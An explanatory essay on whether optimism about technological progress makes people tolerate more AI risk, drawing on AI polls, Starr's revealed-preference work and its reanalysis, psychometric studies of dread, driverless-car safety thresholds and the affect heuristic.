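# How expectations of technological progress affect public tolerance of AI risk

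## Tolerance of AI risk and how it is measured

Public tolerance of AI risk is the degree to which people put up with the dangers AI may bring. Researchers study it with polls, interviews and experiments, and they took most of their ideas from older work on nuclear power, chemicals and other hazards. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr asked how much risk a society accepts for a benefit. In the 1970s psychologists developed the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on scales and researchers look for the dimensions that underlie the ratings. People who expect technology to improve life may put up with more danger from AI and ask for fewer rules, but these are separate claims.

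In April 2026 an AI interviewer run by the polling company YouGov asked an American woman aged 55 or over what she would say to the heads of the biggest AI companies. She said "I believe in AI" and mentioned its uses in medicine and diagnostics, but she also worried that it was growing so fast that it was already writing its own code. She did not want technology executives like Elon Musk and Sam Altman to determine how her government acts. She wanted limits that the companies do not set for themselves, and she thought society had to settle the matter now.

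### Four things that pass for one

Perceived risk is how risky a person judges something to be, whatever the measured danger. Risk combines the chance of harm with the size of the harm, and people may mean either when they call something risky. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's industrial-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives the example of a steeplechaser going for a high fence. A spectator who calls it risky often means that a fall would be nasty, whether or not a fall is likely. Similarly, someone who tells a pollster that AI is very risky may expect harm soon, or may think that harm is unlikely but would be terrible. Some researchers therefore ask about the parts separately. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of generative AI in legal disputes, respondents read a scenario and rated how severe its risks were,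 how large they were and how plausible the scenario was. They separately rated whether they accepted the risk, and explained the trade-off in their own words.

That last rating concerns acceptable risk, the level of risk a person says they would agree to given what they get in return. In *Acceptable Risk*, the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff (1994) pointed out that in everyday life people choose courses of action that carry risks, rather than accepting or rejecting the risks in isolation. The same driver may run a greater risk to get past a slow car and a smaller one by putting off the trip home until well after the bars close, if waiting is little trouble. Fischhoff thought people lose this context so easily that they might do best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk" altogether. The woman in YouGov's interviews gave no such level, and when a poll asks whether AI's risks are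 acceptable without saying what people would get in return, each respondent is left to imagine a different trade-off.

Tolerance may also depend on who benefits. Fischhoff proposed that a technology is acceptable to society only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member, and contrasted this with cost-benefit tests, which add up everyone's gains and losses and so let a large total gain offset the misery of a few. A respondent could think AI's benefits outweigh its risks for the country but not for truck drivers, and a single question about "society" would record only the first opinion.

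Tolerating a risk means going along with it in practice, whether by choice, out of ignorance or for lack of a way to object. In the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running on his interstate around the clock. His main worry was job losses, including his own. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Theusch tolerates the risk, but it would be odd to say he accepts it.

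The Health and Safety Executive used the word more narrowly, to mean living with a risk for the sake of certain benefits, trusting that someone is controlling it properly, and still wanting it reduced where possible. It distinguished this from accepting a risk, which means being prepared to take it more or less as it is. The regulator's kind of tolerance is therefore conditional, while Theusch's is closer to resignation. It would be hard to tell the two apart by observing only what people do.

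Support for regulation means wanting the government to set and enforce limits. Stephanie Stewart, a junior-high science teacher in Utah who spoke to the same two reporters, regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests. She is also deeply concerned about its effects on children and frustrated by the president's opposition to AI regulation. Her use of AI is consistent with these views. If people tolerate a risk partly because they trust that it is properly controlled, then those who want to keep using a technology have a reason to want rules for it. It is therefore unsafe to treat people's use of AI as consent, or their hope about it as a wish for fewer rules.

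A question's wording determines which of these four things a poll measures. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University Poll from September 2026 that asked Americans how important it was for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and whether they supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Only the second question names a tradeoff, so its answers give some indication of what people would give up for safety. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll from the same month that asked whether AI was moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. That question did not ask about danger or law, though its answers are easily read as views on both.

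Surveys of AI risk commonly ask about job loss, misinformation, misuse by criminals or governments, loss of human control, and extinction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on public support for military AI, asked whether AI would cause widespread unemployment, risked taking control over people's lives, would help parties manipulate voters, and could threaten humanity's existence if developed unchecked. It asked four separate questions about benefits, because a person can see large benefits and large risks at once, and a single scale from good to bad would hide that. A Quinnipiac University poll also made respondents choose which concerned them more, people using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. These dangers call for different rules, and a person can tolerate one and fear another. Some people worry instead that AI is too restricted, which was one of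 the categories of concern in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic's study of users of its chatbot Claude.

### Two routes from optimism to tolerance

Expecting technological progress could raise a person's tolerance of AI risk by making AI seem less risky or by making the same risk seem worth taking. Suppose a woman rates the danger of an AI system at 7 out of 10 but would accept no more than 5 for the benefits she expects, so she objects to it. If she becomes more hopeful about technology, her estimate of the danger might fall to 4, below her limit. Or she might still rate the danger at 7 but expect larger benefits and raise her limit to 8. In either case, she drops her objection. In symbols, she tolerates the system when R ≤ A(B), where R is the perceived risk and A(B) is the most risk she would accept for an expected benefit B. Optimism can lower R, or it can raise B and with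 it A(B).

There is some reason to take both routes seriously. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a common pattern across many fields in which people who see more risk in a technology tend to see less benefit in it, which fits the first route. The second route follows from Fischhoff's example of the driver who knows that overtaking is dangerous and does it anyway.

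A poll that measures only whether people favour AI cannot distinguish the two kinds of tolerance, but they should respond differently to events. People who tolerate AI because they think the danger is small could change their minds after a bad accident or a frightening test result. People who see great danger but accept it for the expected benefits are more likely to change their minds if those benefits, such as new medicines, never arrive. The two groups also differ over regulation. The first sees little need for it, while the second has good reason to want the danger reduced but might firmly oppose rules that would remove the benefits. Optimism could therefore raise or lower demand for regulation, depending partly on how much of the benefit people think regulation would remove.

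### The chain of claims

The assumption that hopeful publics get loosely regulated AI holds only if four things are true, each leading to the next:

1. People expect progress. They are techno-optimists, who believe that technology on balance makes life better and will go on doing so, more than techno-pessimists, who believe the reverse.
2. The expectation shapes their view of AI's risks, by either route.
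3. That view sets how strongly they want AI regulated.
4. The demand reaches policy.

Any link can fail while the others hold. People might love vaccines and washing machines but see AI as different, which breaks the second link. They might think AI is dangerous but distrust the government that would regulate it, which weakens the third. Stewart's complaint is about the fourth, because she wants rules and thinks the government is letting the companies do whatever they want. Unlike the others, the fourth link can't be measured by surveys alone, because only the record of laws and enforcement can show whether people got what they wanted from the government. This link is tested most when governments have to decide before anyone has proved harm, because they then have less evidence to cite and may rely more on what the public will tolerate.

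Expectations of progress can also affect support for regulation without changing how people see the risks. An optimist may oppose regulation because, for instance, delay would lead to deaths that a new medicine could prevent. A study that found optimists less keen on rules would therefore not show that their view of the risks was the reason.

### How to read the evidence

A representative sample is a group chosen so that its answers can stand for a whole population. Pollsters usually get one by giving every member of the population a known chance of selection. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone, from a panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits in this way. It reported a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. For a purely random sample, the margin is about 0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size,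 or 2.1 points for 2,140 people. Real polls have larger margins, mainly because pollsters weight the answers to match the population, which reduces precision. The margin covers only chance variation in who is selected, not errors caused by leading questions or by differences in opinion between people who took part and people who refused.

A large sample is not necessarily representative. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview and heard from 80,508 people in 159 countries, over 37 times as many as AP-NORC, but all of them had already chosen to use the product. The interviewer also asked about hopes before worries, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led people to dwell on the positive. Such interviews can show what kinds of hopes and worries people have, but they are poor evidence of how common those are in a country. The same limit applies to the interview with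 the woman mentioned at the start. YouGov drew her from people who had opted in to a chat with an AI, and warns that they do not represent the nation.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together. If optimists about technology also tend to rate AI as less risky, their optimism may have lowered their estimate of the risk, or finding AI harmless may have made them more optimistic about technology. A third factor, such as a secure job or trust in institutions, may also produce both. Researchers can adjust for such factors only if they measured them.

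Correlations also weaken when they pass through an intermediate variable. If optimism correlates at −0.4 with perceived risk, perceived risk correlates at 0.4 with support for regulation, and nothing else connects optimism to support for regulation, then optimism and support for regulation correlate at only −0.16. Optimism then accounts for less than 3% of the variation in support for regulation.

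An experiment establishes the direction of influence through random assignment. A researcher might give a random half of the respondents an article about AI finding cancers early and the other half an article about gardening, then ask everyone how risky AI is. Because the groups were formed at random, they differ on average only in what they read, so a gap in the ratings that is too large to be due to chance must come from the article. However, one article is a weak substitute for an outlook formed over a lifetime, and its effect may fade within a day.

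A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choices. A respondent might see two AI systems. One helps find new medicines, carries a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a serious accident and is overseen by an independent inspector. The other saves office workers an hour a day, carries a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of a serious accident and is overseen only by its maker. The respondent picks one, then repeats the task with pairs that have new randomly chosen features. If people choose systems with an inspector 58% of the time and systems without one 42% of the time, having an inspector raises a system's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, averaged over the other features.

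This design is unusually good for telling the two routes apart because each package includes a stated risk. If optimists still choose the 1 in 1,000 system more often than pessimists do, that points to the second route, in which the same risk looks worth taking. This evidence is not conclusive, because optimists may privately disbelieve the stated figure and respondents do not have to live with the consequences of their choices.

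The last tool is a warning against the ecological fallacy when comparing countries. The fallacy is inferring what is true of individuals from group averages. As an example, suppose two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, have 100 people each.

| | Optimists | Of these, want strict AI rules | Pessimists | Of these, want strict AI rules | All who want strict AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 4 (20%) | 36% |
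| Belmar | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 48 (60%) | 64% |

In both Arden and Belmar, optimists are 20 points more likely than pessimists to want strict rules. Yet Arden, which has four times as many optimists as Belmar, has far less demand for strict rules, so the national figures alone could suggest that optimism makes people want fewer rules. The gap between the countries must come from something else that sets Belmar apart, perhaps a recent scandal over a government algorithm or a long habit of regulating industry. The national averages describe the two countries correctly, but they don't show how optimism and the wish for rules are related in individuals. To learn that, a researcher has to compare people within the same country before asking what explains the remaining difference between countries.

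## How much risk people accept for a benefit

A(B) is the most risk people would accept for an expected benefit B. How much risk a hopeful public would accept for AI's benefits depends on how steeply A(B) rises with B.

### What accident records suggest

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr used statistics of accidental death to look for the relation between benefit and the risk people accept. He reasoned that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its costs by trial, error and correction, so the death rate of a long-used technology shows roughly how much risk people have accepted. Economists call this a revealed preference, because the researcher infers what people want from their behavior rather than their statements. Starr had to assume that national accident records were good enough to show consistent patterns, and that the preferences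 behind those patterns would last long enough to predict later choices.

He then compared each activity's death rate with its estimated dollar value to the people involved. Accepted risk seemed to rise with about the third power of benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as deadly and still be accepted. People also seemed willing to accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as the supply of electricity. It seemed to him that people judged other risks by comparing them with the rate of death from disease.

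If these figures applied to AI, someone who expected twice as much benefit from it would accept eight times the risk. But people would accept only a thousandth as much risk from AI they cannot avoid as from AI they choose to use. The self-driving trucks that Theusch, the Minnesota driver, pictures on his interstate would be AI he cannot avoid.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data for a research project of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Starr had based the cubic rule partly on miners, whose accident rates rose with about the cube of their hourly wage. Because miners would earn a wage even without danger, Otway and Cohen counted only pay above a basic rate as payment for danger. They put that rate at about $2.00 an hour for bituminous coal mining in 1967. The relation between accident rates and payment for danger was then almost linear.

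Whether accepted risk seems to rise with the cube of the benefit or in a straight line can depend on what the researcher counts as the benefit. Suppose a fairly safe mine pays $2.50 an hour and a dangerous one pays $3.00. Total pay is 20% higher at the dangerous mine, so the cubic rule predicts about 1.7 times as many accidents (1.2 cubed). Pay above the basic $2.00 is twice as high, so a straight-line rule predicts twice as many. Much the same difference in danger could therefore fit either rule. Actual mining pay also did not follow danger closely. Larger mines generally paid more than smaller ones, although the smaller ones had more accidents.

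Starr had also compared activities across society as a whole. For the voluntary ones, Otway and Cohen found that the best fit had risk rising with benefit to the power of 1.8, not 3. For the involuntary ones, Starr had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen dropped it and got a power of about 6 from the other three.

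| What the curve covers | Accepted risk rises with | Doubling the benefit multiplies accepted risk by |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's general rule | B³ | 8 |
| Voluntary activities, recalculated | B^1.8 | 3.5 |
| Involuntary activities, recalculated | B⁶ | 64 |
| Miners, counting only pay above the basic wage | B, roughly | 2 |

The figure of 64 is unreliable, and Otway and Cohen did not take it seriously. They fitted the curves only to test the cubic rule impartially, and they warned that with so few data points, moving one can change the result greatly.

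The thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks is also unreliable. If both kinds of accepted risk rise with the cube of the benefit, the gap is the same at every level of benefit. With powers of 1.8 for voluntary risks and 6 for involuntary ones, each doubling of the benefit shrinks the gap by a factor of 2^4.2, or about 18, so a gap of 1,000 falls to about 3 after two doublings and then reverses. Otway and Cohen still thought that control and the chance to avoid a risk were important to whether people accept it, but they doubted that Starr's data could measure the effect.

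Starr's dollar values for benefits were also shaky. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would vanish without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the entire output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries was only about $100 per person. If accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the predicted risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap Starr thought he had found between voluntary and involuntary activities.

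Accident records, however good, show how many people died, but not how dangerous people thought an activity was or whether they had any say in it. They therefore measure tolerance rather than acceptance. Starr noted that car travel spread as it became safer, and took the level at which the risk settled as society's judgement of acceptable risk. Otway and Cohen replied that disposable incomes roughly quadrupled while participation in car travel rose about sevenfold, so more people could simply afford a car. Accident records help even less with AI, because trial, error and correction can reveal a society's preferences only about errors it survives.

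### What people say when asked

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues instead asked people how much risk they would accept for a benefit. Their respondents were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. The study became the model for the psychometric paradigm. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated it almost exactly with Americans recruited online in 2013.

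Respondents judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. In the 2013 version, one group rated only the benefits to society and another rated only the risk of dying. Each person gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times more benefit or risk than the lowest item. Everyone then said whether each item was too risky, acceptable at present, or could be riskier, and by what factor. The researchers divided perceived risk by that factor to get a score for acceptable risk. Motor vehicles, for example, had a perceived risk of 50, and respondents wanted them 7.9 times safer, which gives an acceptable risk of 6.3. Everyone also rated every item on nine seven-point scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, and whether it kills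 people one at a time or in large numbers.

In a 1978 study, perceived risk was unrelated to perceived benefit, but people were willing to accept more risk from activities seen as more beneficial. The correlation between acceptable risk and perceived benefit was 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. This weakly supports Starr's idea that people accept more risk for greater benefits, since even the higher correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation.

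The repeat study did not find even that relationship. Its 75 respondents, surveyed in 2013, ranked the risks and the benefits in nearly the same order as the League's members had, but the correlations between benefit and acceptable risk were −0.12 and −0.19, neither distinguishable from zero. They also judged risks to be too high less often, about 26% of the time compared with 50% in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason for this drop is that many of these activities had become safer.

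Some of the 2013 answers are hard to believe, though. People who had rated risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but left smoking as it was, even though they saw smoking as far riskier and the two as equally voluntary. Fox-Glassman and Weber had found in a pilot that this part of the survey was demanding. The instructions also said that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action, such as legislation, so a respondent who thinks smoking is deadly but would not ban it might well tick "acceptable". The failed replication is therefore some, but not strong, evidence against a link between benefit and accepted risk.

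Neither study quite answers the question about optimists, because each compares the average scores of 30 activities. This comparison can show whether people accept more risk from surgery than from spray cans, but not whether someone who expects more benefit from surgery than other people do would accept a riskier operation.

### Dread and the unknown

Ratings on the nine scales were correlated. For example, people who thought a risk was new also tended to think that those exposed to it did not understand it. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that can summarize many such ratings. Two dimensions accounted for about 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013.

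Slovic took the method further in *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987), which uses ratings of 18 characteristics to map 81 hazards on two dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk combines catastrophe, fatal outcomes, lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits. Unknown risk combines newness, delayed harm and harm that people or scientists cannot observe. Bicycles score low on both, and nuclear reactor accidents score high on both. Dread mattered most for policy, since the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted.

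In the 2013 data, people perceived slightly less risk from hazards that scored higher on the unknown dimension, once dread was taken into account. They rated handguns and smoking, which are old and familiar, among the riskiest items on the list.

Lay people and experts can disagree widely about the risk of nuclear power. *Rating the Risks*, by Slovic and colleagues, describes how four groups ranked the 30 activities by risk before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The League members and a group of students ranked nuclear power first. Members of an Active Club, a business and professional association, ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it 20th.

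The experts' ratings followed estimated annual deaths so closely that Slovic and colleagues concluded the experts meant little else by "risk". Lay people's ratings followed annual deaths only moderately. Lay people scored nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic they rated: involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They did not score X-rays this way, although X-rays also involve radiation.

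The two sides also disagreed about facts. Slovic and colleagues asked people to imagine a disastrous year for nuclear power. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. A government-sponsored safety study of the period had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening in a given year. That is less than 0.002 expected deaths a year, a negligible risk to someone who measures risk by annual deaths.

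The public and experts need not divide over AI as they did over nuclear power, which looked safe to experts because they expected it to cause few deaths a year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction equals about 8,000 expected deaths a year, so even someone who cares only about annual deaths has reason to worry about AI, unless they think the probability is far smaller than that.

### Where AI falls on the map

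*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a paper on attitudes to AI and road safety, describes AI as a typical example of a hazard that is new and that people feel they have little control over. That should place AI near the more worrying hazards on Slovic's map.

For *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in the IT sector. Respondents used seven-point scales to rate seven digital hazards. They rated each hazard's overall riskiness, then rated it on five scales for dread and four for how unknown it seemed.

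| Hazard | Riskiness | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least known of the seven hazards and in the middle for dread, yet respondents rated it less risky than all the others except browsing the web. Being new and poorly understood evidently did not make it look dangerous, which fits the 2013 findings on older hazards. Respondents also disagreed more about AI's riskiness than about that of any other hazard.

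The comparison is a little unfair, because malware and identity theft are harms by definition, while generative AI is a tool with many uses. The survey defined it as software that creates images, text or video and gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, so respondents were rating the chatbots on their office computers and may well not have been thinking of autonomous weapons or a loss of human control. The 300 respondents were also volunteers from an online panel, so their scores cannot be generalized to Italy, let alone to other countries.

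### How much the two dimensions explain

A two-dimensional map of perceived risk may be too simple. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) covers American surveys on the COVID-19 pandemic, the mpox outbreak and the vaccines against each. For all four subjects, catastrophe, dread and fatality grouped together, as did being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists. But for two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension.

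Many complaints about AI concern control and choice. The YouGov interviewee, for example, did not want technology executives to determine how her government acts. If control is separate from dread, a person could feel calm about AI and still object strongly to having no say in it, and a survey that measures only dread would miss that objection.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, found another weakness using a much longer list of risks. Their Basel Risk Norms contain ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine scales like those of 1978. One dimension, which captured dread, explained most of the variation and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension explained only a little more than the third, fourth or fifth, and some of the scales for newness and the unknown were at least as closely related to the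 dread dimension as to the second. The evidence for a dread dimension therefore looks stronger than the evidence for a separate dimension of the unknown.

The same ratings nonetheless predicted 81.8% of the variation in perceived risk. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg long objected to figures of this kind, arguing that they describe average ratings and that the paradigm explains a much smaller share of the differences between individuals.

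Dread can explain much more of the variation in average ratings of hazards than in individual ratings. Suppose it accounts for a quarter of the variation in individual ratings, and personal quirks that differ from one respondent to the next account for the rest. Averaging the ratings of 100 people reduces the variance due to quirks to about a hundredth of its original size. Dread then accounts for 1/(1 + 3/100), or about 97%, of the variation among the averages, although each person's rating is no easier to predict.

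Among the 300 Italian workers, dread of generative AI correlated at 0.47 with its perceived riskiness, the highest correlation for any of the seven hazards. Even so, dread accounted for only 22% of the variation in how risky workers thought generative AI was, and the unknown dimension accounted for almost none. Dread is therefore a good predictor of which technologies a public will want regulated, but it is much less useful for predicting which people will want AI regulated.

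### How safe a driverless car must be

Driverless cars offer a more direct test because both the danger and the benefit are familiar, and people can compare the machine with a human doing the same job.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, gave 499 people scenarios with different frequencies of traffic deaths and recorded how many accepted each one. They then compared the frequencies that received the same level of acceptance for driverless cars and for human drivers. To be tolerable, driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, applied this result to a world average of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 people a year and calculated that about three to five would be tolerable with driverless cars.

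Liu, Yang and Xu also found a stricter standard, which they called broadly acceptable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's, or roughly 0.2 deaths per 100,000. The two standards resemble the British regulator's distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it. They differ so much that a figure for "acceptable" risk means little without knowing which one the researchers meant.

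*Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, a later study by Liu, Wang and Vincent in China and South Korea, found the same factor of four to five. Even when respondents were told that a driverless car and a human-driven car were equally safe, they accepted less risk from the driverless car. Lower trust in the driverless car explained the difference, but negative feelings about it did not. This suggests that safety statistics alone may not win people over, since these respondents already had them.

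Part of the demand for extra safety may come from people's high opinion of their own driving rather than from anything about machines. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites earlier research in which most people rated their own driving as above average. A driver who believes she is twice as safe as the average would need a car twice as safe as the average just to avoid what she sees as a loss. The paper also reports that pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer from other people's driving and have less control to give up, view driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers do.

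People want driverless cars to be four or five times as safe as human drivers. That factor is modest next to Starr's thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks, perhaps because a passenger in a driverless car has still chosen to get in. These studies do not show whether people who are hopeful about technology require less safety than others, a comparison that would test whether optimism raises acceptable risk.

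### What chance of an AI catastrophe people would accept

No known survey asks people what probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept, though one may exist. Pollsters have asked closely related questions.

Respondents to the questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) rate how likely AI is to lead to human extinction in the next decade or two and how great the impact would be. They then choose whether to accelerate AI progress, keep the current pace, slow down or pause indefinitely. These questions measure perceived risk and a policy preference, but not the most risk respondents would accept, which ought to connect the two. The likelihood slider starts at 0% and moves in steps of one percentage point, so someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 has to answer either zero or 1%, which is 100 times their estimate.

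Experts have not agreed on a number either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports a public consultation and a survey in which 166 experts rated 98 statements about the levels of risk or capability that should trigger extra precautions. Participants generally agreed that different kinds of stakeholders should set the thresholds together and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, but it remained unclear what the thresholds should be.

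Many people seem to want confirmation that advanced AI is safe before it is built, rather than a numerical limit on its risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI, surveyed Americans about AI that matches human experts. Majorities thought its benefits were a good reason to develop it and its risks a good reason not to. But most wanted developers either never to build it or to build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe.

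The condition is vague, because "safe" could mean no risk at all or a risk as low as that of flying. Respondents who mean no risk would never agree, since no developer can promise that, but those who mean a risk like that of flying might agree once the evidence was good enough. A question that offered a few probabilities to choose from would show how many respondents hold each view.

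## Why technologies that seem useful also seem safe

Optimism about technological progress could make people tolerate more AI risk by making the danger look smaller. This would happen easily if judgments of benefit influenced judgments of risk, and psychologists have often found signs that they do. People tend to see smoking, alcoholic drinks and food additives as very risky and not very beneficial, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky.

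Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, used two different measures and found a robust inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. They concluded that people confound the two, and that this is linked to their overall evaluation of an activity. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

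Danger and usefulness are separate facts, so the tendency to see useful technologies as safe needs explaining. Roller skates are fun and a car may hit the skater, but neither fact affects the other. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, thought that in the real world danger and usefulness should, if anything, rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are very dangerous and do little good. Cigarettes are an exception.

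### One feeling behind two answers

Their explanation was the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something by whether they feel it is good or bad. Asked how risky nuclear power is, people may answer the easier question of how they feel about it. If they do the same when asked about its benefits, both answers come from one feeling, so people who like nuclear power will rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it will do the reverse.

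Another possible explanation is that people weigh the pros and cons with some care and then report the net result on whichever scale the researcher gives them. Someone who concludes that nuclear power is bad on balance would then rate it high on risk and low on benefit without using a shortcut.

Finucane and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by putting people under time pressure. Careful weighing takes longer than a gut feeling, so a deadline should make people rely more on the feeling and strengthen the inverse relation. They asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits to Australian society of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half the students had 5.2 seconds per item, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The rest had no time limit.

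The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak. It reaches the conventional threshold (p = 0.05) only on a one-sided test, which assumes that time pressure could not have weakened the relation. A two-sided test would give about 0.11. The time pressure was also mild, since the hurried students took 4.4 seconds per rating and the others took 5.5.

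In the second experiment, participants read a short text about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives that stressed either high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The affect heuristic predicts that a text about benefits alone will also change the risk rating, because it changes the feeling on which people base both ratings. The results supported this, with a correlation of −0.74 between changes in the risk and benefit ratings.

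*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with the original materials and 1,552 people, half of them American and half British. Participants rated each technology from 1 to 10, read the texts and rated the technologies again. The correlation was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one.

Those figures look enormous, but each rests on only 12 points, one for each combination of technology and text. They show that the two ratings moved in opposite directions very regularly, and say nothing about how far people moved. The average changes are more informative:

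| The text stressed | Rating it did not discuss | Predicted change | Actual change (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The third row is the most relevant to optimism. People who read only about a technology's benefits rated it about 0.6 points less dangerous afterward. The woman in the earlier example, who rated an AI system's danger at 7 and would accept no more than 5, would still object after a change of that size. Neither experiment included AI.

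The fourth row does not fit the theory. Texts describing a technology's benefits as small, such as one explaining that natural gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or running motors, lowered people's ratings of benefit but did not raise their ratings of risk. Efendic and colleagues suggest that learning about modest benefits may not stir much feeling, or that people sense that useless technologies are rarely dangerous. If the same holds for AI, disappointing products would make people less willing to accept its risks without making those risks seem larger.

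The replication confirms that information about either a technology's risks or its benefits changes judgments of the other. It does not confirm that feelings are the reason, because neither team showed that the text changed the ratings by changing people's feelings. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may just hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Their evidence on mood is also puzzling, because the two judgments were slightly more closely tied among Americans in a pleasant mood, whereas earlier work they cite found that a bad mood strengthened the tie.

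### Comparing hazards and comparing people

These results seem to conflict with the 1978 study of 30 hazards, which found perceived risk unrelated to perceived benefit. Much of the conflict disappears once one separates comparisons between hazards from comparisons between people. The hazards that people on average find riskier may be no less beneficial, even if the people who find any one of them riskier also find it less beneficial, as these invented scores out of 7 show:

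| | Hopeful person: risk, benefit | Wary person: risk, benefit | Average: risk, benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 5, 7 | 7, 5 | 6, 6 |
| Smoking | 5, 3 | 7, 1 | 6, 2 |
| Vaccination | 1, 7 | 3, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Card games | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Average ratings show no relation between risk and benefit. For example, people on average rate surgery and smoking as equally risky but very different in benefit. For every item, however, hopeful people see less risk and more benefit than wary people do.

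The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit also depends heavily on which hazards are on the list. The 1978 list included surgery and motor vehicles, which are both dangerous and useful. In Finucane's study, the ratings of students who were not rushed produced a correlation of −0.75 across 23 items, but only −0.62 without cigarettes and solar power. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked young Swedish adults about 64 activities, including taking ecstasy, having an affair, vaccination and reading a book. The correlation was −0.85 across all the activities but only −0.35 among the recreational ones.

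Skagerlund and colleagues also had one group rate only the risks and another only the benefits. The two groups' average ratings of each activity had a correlation of −0.86, so the pattern can't come only from people keeping their own two answers consistent. The researchers believe the Swedish participants shared feelings about each activity, which may explain the correlation. The choice of activities may also explain it, because taking ecstasy is more dangerous than reading a book and arguably does less good.

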